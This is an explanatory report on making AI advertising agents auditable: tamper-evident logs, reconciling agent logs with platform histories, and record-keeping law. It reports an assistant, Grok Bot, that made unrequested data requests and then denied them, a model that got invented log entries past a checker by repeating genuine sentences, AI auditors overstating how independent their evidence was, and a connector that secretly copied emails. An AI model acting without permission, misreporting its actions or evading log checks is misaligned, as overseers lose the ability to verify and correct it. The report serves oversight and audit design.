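Each recipient needs a separate fingerprint. If Birch took one fingerprint of the whole list of 5,000 addresses, nobody could check the other 4,999 after one customer was deleted. Birch could also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the data has to be deleted. This makes copies in old backups unreadable too, as long as nobody has backed up the key.

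The deletion should have its own entry in the chain, with the date, the item, the reason and the person who ordered it. Otherwise an auditor cannot tell a lawful deletion from a lost file. After the deletion, the auditor also cannot check whether emails to that customer followed the rule about who may receive them. Birch can reduce this loss by having someone outside the team check the recipient against the approval before the deletion and sign a record of the result that leaves out the address.

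### Why a log cannot prove that nothing is missing

None of these methods detects an action that the harness never logged. Zhao proves that this gap is unavoidable when the auditor has only the log. Applied to Alder, the argument goes as follows:

1. Birch claims that Lee approved every ad its agent created in November. Its log contains 60 ads, each with a valid approval.
2. In one possible history, the agent created only those 60 ads, and the claim is true.
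3. In another, the agent also created a 61st ad without approval, and the log omits it. The claim is false.
4. The log is identical in both histories, so any method of judging the claim from the log alone gives the same verdict in both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

A signature or a checkpoint does not help, because the omitted ad was never among the entries that Birch signed or sent to Alder.

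The proof relies on a simplified model of the parties, with these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it write their own log. They may omit actions but never log one that the agent did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records what passes through it, and the audited team cannot alter or forge its records.
- An approval that an independent writer recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.
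- A record counts as complete only if it contains every event of its kind in the period.

Some of these assumptions are optimistic. Someone who stole Lee's password could make the third one false. A harness can also log events that never happened, which would violate the first. Dropping the first assumption strengthens the conclusion about the agent's log, because a reader would then have to worry about invented entries as well as missing ones.

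Refuting the claim is much easier. Suppose an independent record shows that Birch's agent created a particular ad. Suppose also that the log of Alder's approval system is complete for the period when Lee could have approved that ad, and it contains no approval. Then the ad was unapproved and the claim is false, even if every other ad complied and Birch has lost many other records.

Supporting the claim requires independent records that include the values Lee approved and would have revealed any unapproved ad. Zhao's conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, because an agent might act through a route that the independent writer doesn't cover.

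### Harnesses that wrote false records

Zhao's result is a proof and includes no measurements. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested real harnesses, but only on coding tasks, such as repairing a program that fails a test. Error rates may differ for advertising, though harnesses write their logs in much the same way in both fields.

None of the 16 agent frameworks whose source code was examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three came closest, with an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, and one of those logs had a checksum. The other thirteen had nothing similar. A language model made these judgements and had to cite the file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit on the last. No human checked this question, so one or two frameworks may be misjudged,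 but the overall finding is probably right.

The team then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also found that the SWE-agent harness lost content without any interference. It accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, or sends a call with an argument the harness doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The saved records were accurate, and nothing in them suggested a gap.

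The team found that 33 of the 365 records it had not altered would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. An organisation's risk of misleading records therefore depends partly on which harness it picks, and reading the logs will not reveal the problem. For example, an advertising agent with the same harness could try to set three budgets in one reply, and the log would show only the one it sent on the second attempt.

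### What careful readers missed

Dai and colleagues tested whether three AI models and a panel of people could detect altered records by reading them. They had five harnesses perform 14 tasks, then removed, changed or invented something in one place in each of 115 records. Each reader saw one copy at a time and judged whether anyone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
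|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean records as altered. The human figures are based on the majority verdict of three people per record. Larger alterations were no easier for Claude to detect than smaller ones.

The alterations were deliberately hard to spot. Before using them, the team checked that a strong model could not tell the altered copies from the originals side by side. Clumsier tampering would presumably be easier to catch, but someone hiding an unapproved ad has good reason to be careful.

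Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked outright whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted faithful records more often than incomplete ones, 11 of 14 compared with 8 of 14. Both were much better at detecting invented sentences, which Claude flagged in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

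Even so, the three models identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when they had the records, compared with 17 per cent or less when they had only the final code. So a log can help Birch find out why an ad failed, even if it is poor evidence against Birch.

The models also overestimated how well the records supported their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label each one as either the agent's own words or backed by other material. In a mechanical check of the same passages, the share backed by other material was 18 to 55 percentage points lower than the models' labels indicated. If Alder asks an AI model to audit Birch's log, Alder should not rely on the model's assurance that the evidence is independent.

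### What a second record revealed

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness, where the harness could not write to it. One part logged every message between the harness and the model, and the other logged the programs the agent started and the files it changed. Each entry was chained to the one before, and a public service timestamped the latest entry.

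Comparing the ledger with the harness's record in both directions caught all 28 of the false records that the hash chain had passed. Anything in the ledger but missing from the record was an omission, and anything in the record but missing from the ledger was an invention or a change.

The strictest test used 84 new runs with a model from a third vendor, and the team fixed every comparison rule before the first run. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Among the 84 unaltered records, the search for inventions and changes flagged none, and the search for omissions correctly flagged 15 because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

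An earlier test shows how much the results depend on those rules. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions the team had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms were harmless and occurred because a run's last output never goes back to the model, so it never reaches that part of the ledger. After the team added exceptions for such cases, only one clean record was still flagged. The team added some of those exceptions after reading the records, so 37 of 115 is a fairer guide to the false alarms an organisation would see in its first month.

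The team also gave a model the rules and asked it to get made-up entries past them. All 65 of its attempts with new text failed, but it succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence, because the rule required only that the ledger contain that sentence. The team then changed the rule so that each ledger entry could match only one entry in the record, and the model failed on all 50 attempts.

A ledger of messages can also be wrong if a result is changed before it is logged. In 14 further runs, the team changed any failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The ledger's messages then contained the false result, and an AI reader given the ledger believed it. The other part of the ledger recorded the test program's own failure signal, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Similarly, if Birch's harness wrongly reported to the agent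 that an ad was paused, a copy of their conversation would repeat the error, but the platform's record of the ad would not.

### Second writers for ads and messages

A second writer is a party or system outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the agent's actions. In advertising, second writers already keep many of the records that Dai and colleagues had to create.

| Second writer | What its record can confirm | What it can miss |
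|---|---|---|
| The platform, in its change history | The creation or change of an ad, its time and often the login | Whether Lee approved it |
| The mail gateway | Each email's recipient, time and attachment | Emails sent through another service |
| The permission server, such as Alder's approval system | Who approved which values, and when | Whether the agent then did something else |
| The bank or card company, in the payment record | The amount, date and payee | Free posts and listings, and which ad caused a charge |
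| The seller of advertising space, in its log | The order it received, with the budget and dates | Orders that went to other sellers |

Whether a record's writer counts as independent depends on whom the reader distrusts. Birch's mail gateway is outside the agent's control, so Birch can use it to check the agent. If Alder suspects that Birch is hiding something, Alder needs records from Meta, its own bank or its own approval system. Alder should also use its own login to download Meta's history, since Birch could edit an export before sending it.

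Dai and colleagues had the same problem, because their ledger proves little if the organisation that keeps it is dishonest. So they retrieved the model vendor's own stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. Birch may be able to do the same with its model vendor.

Matching records can contain the same false claim. If the agent describes a pine table as "solid oak", its log and Meta's copy of the ad will match. They confirm what the agent published, but Alder needs to check its product data to find out whether the description was accurate.

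### What Google's and Meta's histories contain

Google's change history goes back two years and covers budgets, bids, targeting, ads and account settings such as billing, according to Google's *Review your account history*. It includes changes made through Google's programming interface, which an agent would normally use. It does not track password changes, so someone investigating a stolen login will need another source for those.

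The history may not show who requested an agent's change. Google's *About change history* says the user column contains an email address for changes made in the ordinary web interface, but may contain only "Google Ads API" or a tool's name for changes made through the programming interface. Dana's name might therefore be missing, leaving only Birch's log to connect the change to her request. A missing entry also doesn't always mean that nothing changed, because Google warns that the history sometimes omits account-level changes and changes that its own representatives make during consultations.

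Software can retrieve a more detailed history, but for a much shorter period. According to Google's documentation, each change event includes the old and new values, the email of the user who made the change and the route it came through. But Google rejects requests for events more than 30 days old and returns at most 10,000 rows per request. If Alder disputes a November budget in February, Birch can still look it up by hand in the two-year history, but it will have the detailed events only if somebody saved them within 30 days. A new change can take up to three minutes to appear, according to an older version of Google's *change event* documentation, so a check run immediately after an action may raise a false alarm.

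Meta's *Ad Account, Activities* lists the application behind each change, as well as the person, the time, the affected object and the type of event. If Birch's agent connects through its own Meta app, the application field may distinguish its work from what Dana did by hand under the same login. The event types include new ads, changes to budgets and targeting, review decisions, charges, new payment methods and people gaining access to the account.

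By default, Meta returns only the past week's events. Meta's *Ad Campaign Activities* describes a start-time setting for requesting earlier events, but neither page gives a retention period. A script that omits the setting could return no changes for early November, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that there were none. The two pages date from 2021 and 2019. Meta's newer connector tool for activity logs draws on the same kind of history, and Birch should test how far back the tool reaches before promising Alder anything.

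According to TikTok's *How to view change logs*, the log records the time, the object's name and number, the activity and the operator, and advertisers can export it. On X, Birch can use the connector's read tools to list existing campaigns. This is weaker than a change history because the list shows a campaign's current budget but not its earlier ones.

Alder should keep its own copy of every platform's history, exported weekly and stored where the agent cannot change it.

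### Comparing 60 log entries with 63 ads

Reconciliation means comparing two records to find what each one lacks. In this invented example, Birch's log lists 60 ads that its agent created in Alder's Meta account in November, while Meta's history lists 63.

Based on the totals, Birch's log seems to be missing three ads, but errors that cancel out don't show up in totals, so Birch has to match the records one by one. It uses the ad number that Meta returned when the agent created each ad, and finds 59 matches.

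| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries without an ad on Meta | 60 − 59 | 1 |
| Ads on Meta without a log entry | 63 − 59 | 4 |
| Ads to investigate | 1 + 4 | 5 |

So there are five discrepancies, although the totals differ by only three. If Birch had looked up only its own 60 log entries on Meta, it would have found the entry with no ad but missed the four ads with no entry. If it had looked up only Meta's 63 ads in the log, it would have missed the entry with no ad.

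The log entry with no match in Meta's history may be for an ad that Meta rejected, if the harness recorded the error as a success, or for one that the agent created in another client's account by mistake. The entry could also be made up, or Meta's history could be incomplete. Birch should look for Meta's original reply and then search its other accounts for the ad number.

The four unlogged ads are more worrying, because Alder may be paying for them and Birch has no record of why they exist. The agent may have created them through an unlogged route, but a person could also have done so, including a thief with Dana's login. Until Birch knows who created them, it cannot calculate its action coverage exactly. The log covers 59 of the agent's 63 ads on Meta, or about 94 per cent, if the agent created all four, and all 59 of its ads there if it created none.

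Each ad on Meta should match only one log entry. If the harness logged the same ad twice under one number, a program that checked only whether the number exists on Meta would accept both entries. The adversarial model exploited this gap in Dai and colleagues' test.

A matching number also shows only that both records are about the same ad. Birch still has to compare the text, link, audience and budget for all 59 ads, then check each ad against Lee's approval. If the log listed a budget of 200 dollars and the real budget was 2,000, the ad would still pass the number check.

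Time zones can also cause false alarms. Birch's log uses UTC, while an auditor may download Meta's events in the account's time zone, so an ad created late on 30 November can appear under November in one record and December in the other. Birch should convert both records to UTC and include an extra day on either side of the period being checked before deciding that an ad is missing.

Some differences will be legitimate, such as maintenance changes by Google's own systems, which appear in Google's history under names like "Google Ads system". Birch should list these exceptions before it sees the month's results. Staff who list them afterwards, under pressure to explain 40 discrepancies, may excuse a real problem.

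### The requests that Grok Bot denied making

A case from November shows that an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong even when no one has tampered with it. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) is about Grok Bot, an assistant that companies can connect to their email, calendars and other tools. NewCore sells a gateway that sits between agents and such tools, and its employees' assistants ran through it.

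Over five days, the gateway logged 31 requests that two bots made without their owners asking for them. The bots requested data from services such as Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and GitHub, sometimes while an owner's laptop was closed. The gateway held each request for up to three minutes and asked the owner to approve it. Nobody did, so none of the requests reached the data.

One of the owners had declined the bot's offers of regular check-ins four times in an afternoon. The next morning, the gateway logged 12 more requests from that bot, according to Buzzarena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*. When the owner asked what it had been doing, the bot searched its history and said it had been inactive and had not contacted any of the services. Its denial therefore concerned that morning's requests. There is no report that the second bot denied anything.

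The bot probably gave an honest answer from an incomplete chat history, but such an answer is just as misleading to an auditor as a lie. According to Social Mag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié*, NewCore thought xAI's servers had probably started the requests as background check-ins, which did not appear in the history the bot could read.

NewCore profits if companies decide they need a gateway, and the count of 31 comes from its own log. But xAI confirmed that the check-ins were a built-in feature, and on 12 November it added a setting to turn them off. The check-ins remain on by default, as Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* also reported. xAI's confirmation therefore supports the central finding, that the agent acted without being asked and its owner could not see this in the chat, even though xAI had the most reason to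 dispute it.

The requests were attempts to read data, and the gateway stopped them all. An advertising agent that starts running in the background with permission to change budgets could do more damage. Birch should ask its supplier which tasks the software can start by itself and where it logs them. Birch could check the answer using a gateway that it controls.

### What all this costs

Computing time is a small part of the burden. The checking tool Aegis has a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added more than 14.7 milliseconds to 5 per cent of them and more than 23.1 milliseconds to 1 per cent. At the median delay, checking the ten calls for Alder's ad would add less than a tenth of a second in total.

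The storage overhead is higher, though still manageable. In Dai and colleagues' strictest test, the ledger had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the team kept every version.

Staff time is probably the largest expense. Each new log format needed its own rule for splitting the file into comparable pieces, though these rules were only 15 to 26 lines long. Someone also has to investigate every mismatch. In the tests that Nian and colleagues cite, the tool that checks calls before they run wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. At that rate, an agency whose agents make 5,000 changes a day would get about 60 false alarms, enough to make staff careless about the real ones.

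A second record also duplicates any personal data it contains. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the check requires, and limiting who can access them and how long they are kept. For Alder's mailings, the gateway might keep fingerprints of the recipients and attachments and leave the messages in Birch's store.

Birch can spend less on reconciliation by checking riskier changes more closely. It should reconcile every new ad, new link and large budget weekly. For small bid changes, it could compare the month's total spending with Meta's bill and examine individual changes only if the two differ.

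### Actions that neither record shows

An action can be missing from both the agent's log and the second writer's. In 2025, Koi Security found a malicious connector posing as the official one for Postmark, an email delivery service. From version 1.0.16, it secretly copied every email to its developer's server, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. Developers were downloading it about 1,500 times a week.

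An agent using this connector would have made an ordinary tool call with the customer's address. The connector added the hidden recipient afterwards, so even a complete and accurate log of the agent's calls would not have contained it. The company's mail gateway could have missed it too, because the email went out through an outside service. Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman said such connectors bypass email gateways. The delivery service's records might have shown the extra recipient, but someone would have had to think to check them.

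New accounts create the same problem. If an agent with a web browser and a payment card opened a second advertising account in Alder's name, the ads it ran there would not appear in the first account's history. Alder might see no trace of them except the charges on the card statement, and free posts from a new account would produce no charges.

The best protection is to block every route that bypasses the log. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection that bypassed the proxy succeeded. Birch could similarly restrict its harness to one exit, the gateway that holds the platforms' tokens, and allow only connectors it has reviewed. Someone could still use a stolen token on another computer, but ads placed that way in Alder's existing account should appear in the platform's history.

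Even then, Zhao points out, no record can prove that every action went through a recorded route. Birch should therefore not promise Alder that it logs every action, but it can promise that its log has an entry for every ad its agent creates in Alder's Meta account. Alder can check this against a history that Birch does not write.

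## What the law requires to be kept, named and approved

No general law requires the agency, Birch, to keep an audit trail of everything its agent does. The legal duties depend on what an ad sells, how it reaches people and where they live. They cover which records to keep and for how long, who must be named as responsible for the content, and who must approve it beforehand. Most of them bind only one or two of four parties: the advertiser (Alder), Birch, the agent's provider and the platform.

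Suppose Alder and Birch are American companies. The oak-table ad runs only in the United States, so the European rules below would matter to them once Alder started advertising in, say, Ireland.

### Why the AI Act's logging duties rarely reach marketing

The EU's AI Act has three articles on logs, all limited to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires that such a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep any logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority (Birch, in the example).

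None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, without rewording the three articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already on the market by its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

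Annex I covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses such as biometrics, education, hiring and credit scoring. Advertising a table for sale appears in neither annex.

Some marketing work does count as high-risk, because Annex III's entry on recruitment expressly includes placing targeted job ads. If Birch's agent chose who saw an ad for drivers at Alder's warehouse, Birch could have high-risk duties for that campaign from December 2027. It might even take on the provider's heavier duties. Agent Liability EU's *Documenting AI agent risk management for compliance* warns that a deployer that uses a system outside its intended purpose risks being reclassified as a provider. An agency can avoid this risk by keeping its general marketing agent away from job ads.

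Even where Article 12 applies, the company decides much of what the audit trail contains. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records settle a given claim. For most systems, it requires records of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not mention an approver or the budget in a tool call.

Regulation 2026/1744 also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies under its supervision, case by case, to retain any data the office needs to check their compliance. The office mainly supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large platforms, so such an order is more likely to reach the agent's supplier than Birch. The office can impose fines up to five years after an infringement ends, so a supplier that deletes its logs after six months may lack the evidence to defend itself.

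### When AI content needs a label

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and affects far more marketing. It requires deployers to label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) help identify the deployer when several companies work on one ad. They are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. A company that only commissions an ad, and has no control over whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. Employees who work under the agency's instructions, such as Dana, and platforms that only carry the content are not deployers either.

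Birch is therefore the deployer of its agent. Alder's position is less certain, because a client that sets detailed rules for the agent does more than commission an ad. A platform that rewrites an ad with its own AI also does more than carry it, so Meta could not rely on that exclusion for its AI edits. Alder and Birch's contract should specify who adds any labels.

Most ad copy needs no label. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) notes that product descriptions fall outside the labelling duty, so "Solid oak table, 900 dollars plus delivery" should be exempt. But if Birch's agent wrote a post for Alder's blog on whether the flame retardants in sofas are dangerous, the post would probably need a label because it would concern consumer safety.

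The post could still go without a label if someone had reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company held editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. A spell-check is not enough. Lee knows furniture but may know little about toxicology, so Alder might need another reviewer for this post.

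According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the exception also no longer applies if AI makes any substantive edit after the editorial sign-off. If an agent added a paragraph on health risks after the review, the duty to label would apply again, even if a person had checked every other word.

The exception covers only text. Suppose Birch's agent generates a realistic image of the oak table in a sunny dining room that doesn't exist. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes objects and places as well as people, so the image could count as one if viewers would take it for a real photograph. It would then need a label even if Lee had approved it.

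### What the code of practice asks companies to record

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary way to show compliance with these labelling rules. About 190 organisations had signed the code by 31 July, according to Paul, Weiss. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own measures are adequate.

A signatory that relies on the exception for reviewed text must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. It must also describe the measures and staff it uses for reviews. Media companies may instead rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026).

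The final code does not require a record of each review. Under the first draft, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, companies relying on the exception would have had to log the human reviewer and the date of approval. Dropping this requirement saves publishers some work, but Birch could follow the code exactly and be unable to show that anyone had reviewed the flame-retardant post. It should still record the reviewer's name, the time and the exact version reviewed.

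The provider of an AI system that generates content has a separate duty to mark the system's output in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm PLMJ lists further information that providers may include where feasible: the system, its provider, the time, the model version and the type of operation. These fields would help trace a picture to the tool that made it, but they don't include Alder's name or Lee's approval.

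### Whose name the public must see

An ordinary ad is not a conversation, so the AI Act does not require the agent that placed it to disclose that it is AI. If the agent also answers buyers' questions, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. William Fry and Paul, Weiss both report that the Commission's guidelines also require the agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

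Calling the agent an "assistant" is not enough. In a chat about the oak table, it might introduce itself as "an AI agent acting for Alder". The duty falls on the provider, but a provider with thousands of customers cannot know whom each agent represents. Its software therefore needs a field for the principal, which Birch has to fill in correctly.

Older rules require advertising to identify the principal. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires that people be able to identify the person on whose behalf an online commercial communication is made. The business doing the advertising has this duty whether it writes the ads by hand or uses an agent. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act requires marketing emails to include the sender's postal address, and the sender is usually the company whose product the email promotes. For a mailing about the oak table, the sender would usually be Alder,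 even if the email leaves from Birch's account.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places similar duties on platforms. Article 26 requires a platform to show, for each ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main reasons why the viewer is seeing it. If Birch pays the platform and bills Alder later, the ad may have to show both names. The platform depends on Birch for these names, so Birch's records should include the names it entered and its contract with Alder.

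Article 39 also requires "very large" platforms to keep a searchable public archive of ads. The Commission can give a platform this status if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all have it. Until one year after an ad last appeared, the archive must show its content, on whose behalf it ran, who paid for it, when it ran, its main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The archive must not contain personal data about those people.

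These repositories are a useful second record, but they have two weaknesses. First, platforms may not maintain them properly. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because its repository lacked information such as an ad's content and the legal entity that paid for it.

Second, the law requires some entries to omit the most useful fields. If a platform removes an ad as illegal or for breaking its terms, the repository must give the reasons for the removal instead of the content, the principal and the payer. An investigator who wants to know who was behind a fraudulent table ad will probably have to ask the platform or a court.

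Article 30 also requires marketplaces to collect a business's name, address, phone number, email, proof of identity, payment account and any trade-register number before it can sell to EU consumers there. The marketplace must make reasonable efforts to check that this information is reliable. It must keep the information until six months after its relationship with the seller ends, then delete it. Shoppers see the contact and registration details but not the proof of identity or payment account. Small companies are generally exempt from all the DSA duties described here, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large.

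### Political advertising

The EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, comes closer to requiring an audit trail. It also applies to companies that do not think of themselves as political, because an ad can count as political if it is designed to influence a law or regulation and is likely to do so. If Alder paid Birch to run ads against a proposed tax on imported timber, both companies would have to consider these rules.

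Each political ad must carry a label that names its sponsor, meaning the party the ad is prepared or published for. Here the sponsor would be Alder. The label must also name anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and point to a notice with more detail about the money and targeting behind the ad.

Agencies and platforms must record the campaign, the services they provided, the amounts they charged, the source of the money and the sponsor's identity. They must keep these records for seven years after they last prepared, placed or published the ad. The sponsor must supply accurate information. Birch could not avoid the duty by having its agent place the ad, because Birch would still be providing the service.

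The list does not include the person who approved the ad. An investigator could use it to find out that Alder paid for the timber campaign, but Birch would need its ordinary approval records to show that Lee had agreed to the wording. This issue will not arise on every platform, because Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in autumn 2025.

### Platforms that a law designates

Several governments designate platforms for special duties, many of them aimed at scams.

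Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 applies its strictest advertising rules to large platforms designated by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The first platforms designated included Google, Line, Meta and TikTok. Designated platforms must verify the identities of those who commission and fund an ad, and disclose information about both in the ad. They must also disclose when an ad uses a deepfake or AI-generated image of a person. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta one million Taiwan dollars because some Facebook ads did not fully disclose who had commissioned and funded them.

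If Birch, an agency, places an ad in Taiwan for Alder, the platform might treat either one as the party that commissioned it, because Birch ordered the ad but was acting for Alder. Birch should ask the platform which name it wants and store the answer with the ad.

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 is narrower and applies codes of practice to services that the authorities designate. The code for online commerce covers Carousell, Facebook Marketplace, and ads and pages on Facebook, and requires them to verify certain sellers and advertisers. The authorities can also order a service to take specific measures. The police first used this power in September 2025, when they ordered Meta to act against scams on Facebook that impersonated government officials.

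Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, applies to whole designated sectors. The government intended it to cover banks, telecoms companies and certain digital services, including social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging. Businesses in a designated sector must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, and must keep records of this work for six years. These duties begin only when a designation takes effect, so a company should check each sector's status instead of relying on the date of the act.

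None of these schemes requires Alder to record who approved its ads, but under them a platform may refuse the ads until it has verified who is behind them. An agent may trigger this check by opening an account or changing a payment card. Someone authorized by Alder should answer it, because the agent could otherwise submit a false statement of identity in Alder's name.

### Financial ads that need an approver

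Financial regulation goes further and specifies who must approve an ad. In the United States, most securities brokers belong to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's Rule 2210 requires an appropriately qualified registered principal, a supervisor with a particular licence, to approve each retail communication before the firm first uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. Despite the title, this supervisor is the approver here, and the brokerage firm is the principal.

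A written message is a retail communication if it reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve one by one. An agent makes this distinction harder to apply because it can easily write a slightly different email to each of 5,000 investors. The firm would be safer having a registered principal approve the shared template and limiting what the agent can change than arguing that each email was separate correspondence. Posts in interactive online forums are exempt from advance approval if the firm supervises them.

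For retail communications, the firm's records must include:

- a copy of the communication, with the dates of its first and last use
- the name of the registered principal who approved it and the date of approval
- the name of whoever prepared or distributed it, if nobody approved it before use
- the source of any statistical table, chart or graph

Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm must keep these records for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The records do not have to include the tool call, the model version or the material the agent read. A firm could therefore comply with the rule without being able to explain why an agent had promised a 12 per cent return. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology.

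The SEC also regulates how firms store electronic records. A firm can use storage that prevents anyone from changing or erasing them or, since 2023, a system that keeps a time-stamped history of every change and deletion, including who made each one. The SEC calls this history an "audit trail", but it covers only changes to the stored record, not what the agent did.

In the UK, section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits a business from promoting investments unless the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority has authorised the business, an authorised firm has approved the promotion, or an exemption applies. Since February 2024, an authorised firm has generally also needed specific permission from the FCA to approve promotions for unauthorised companies.

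These rules can apply to an ordinary shop. Britain began regulating interest-free "buy now, pay later" loans from outside lenders on 15 July 2026. If Alder offered such a loan to British customers and advertised it, an authorised firm would generally have to approve the promotion. Lee's approval would cover only the picture of the table.

Under the FCA's rules for investment promotions, a firm must keep an adequate record of each promotion it communicates or approves. It must keep most records for at least three years, but the minimum is five years for business under rules derived from the EU's MiFID directive and six for life insurance and pensions. Records about pension transfers must be kept indefinitely. A firm that approves a promotion must also withdraw its approval if it learns that the promotion no longer complies. An agent that keeps rewriting an approved ad therefore creates a legal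 problem for the approving firm as well as the advertiser.

### Sales calls

Record-keeping rules are stricter for an agent that phones people than for one that emails them. The Telemarketing Sales Rule of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers many sales calls to consumers. Under the rule, both the seller, such as Alder, and the telemarketer, such as Birch, must keep records, but they can avoid duplicates by dividing the work in a written agreement.

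Since the FTC amended the rule in 2024, the parties have had to keep most records for five years, up from two. The record of each call includes the calling and called numbers, the time, duration and outcome, and the telemarketer, seller, product and script or recording. The parties must also keep a copy of each substantially different script and each unique prerecorded message for five years after they last use it.

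The rule was written for scripts, but a voice agent makes up its sentences as it speaks. If Birch's agent has only the instruction "offer the oak table and answer questions", keeping that instruction would be a poor record of what the agent told 1,000 people. Birch should keep the system prompt, the product data and, where the law allows, a transcript. Some US states require everyone on a call to agree to a recording, so Birch needs to check the relevant state laws before it stores the audio.

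A seller that relies on a consumer's consent to a call must keep a record of the consumer's name and phone number, the request for consent as the consumer saw it, the consent itself, its date and its purpose. This resembles a good approval record, except that the person giving permission is the one who receives the call, so Alder's approval of the campaign cannot replace the consumer's consent. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under US law, so many calls that use one need the recipient's consent in advance.

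### How data protection law limits the log

The rules so far set minimum periods for keeping records, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may record about people and how long it may keep that information. The limits apply to customers and to Dana and Lee, whose names, logins and decisions appear in Birch's records.

A company needs a legal basis for keeping personal data. If the political advertising regulation requires Birch to store a sponsor's contact details for seven years, that duty is its legal basis. For an ordinary table ad, Birch would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in resolving disputes, which it must weigh against the interests of the people whose data is in the log. It must also tell those people what it keeps and for how long. It cannot collect customers' addresses for an audit and then use them to build an audience for another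 client.

Data minimisation requires Birch to record no more than the purpose needs, which conflicts with the advice to keep what the agent read. For example, a customer might email that she needs a higher table because she uses a wheelchair, and the agent would read this before drafting a reply. A full copy would put health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly, into a log that a dozen people might open. Birch could record the question about table height without the reason, and leave the original email in Alder's mail system under Alder's usual rules.

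Alder decides why and how to use its customers' data, so it is the controller. When Birch's agent emails those customers on Alder's instructions, Birch is normally a processor. At the end of the contract, a processor must delete or return the personal data, as the controller chooses, unless a law requires the processor to keep it. Alder could therefore require Birch to erase the recipients' addresses when the contract ends on 31 December, even though Birch might need them in a later dispute. The contract should state which records Birch may keep for its own defence and which Alder will hold.

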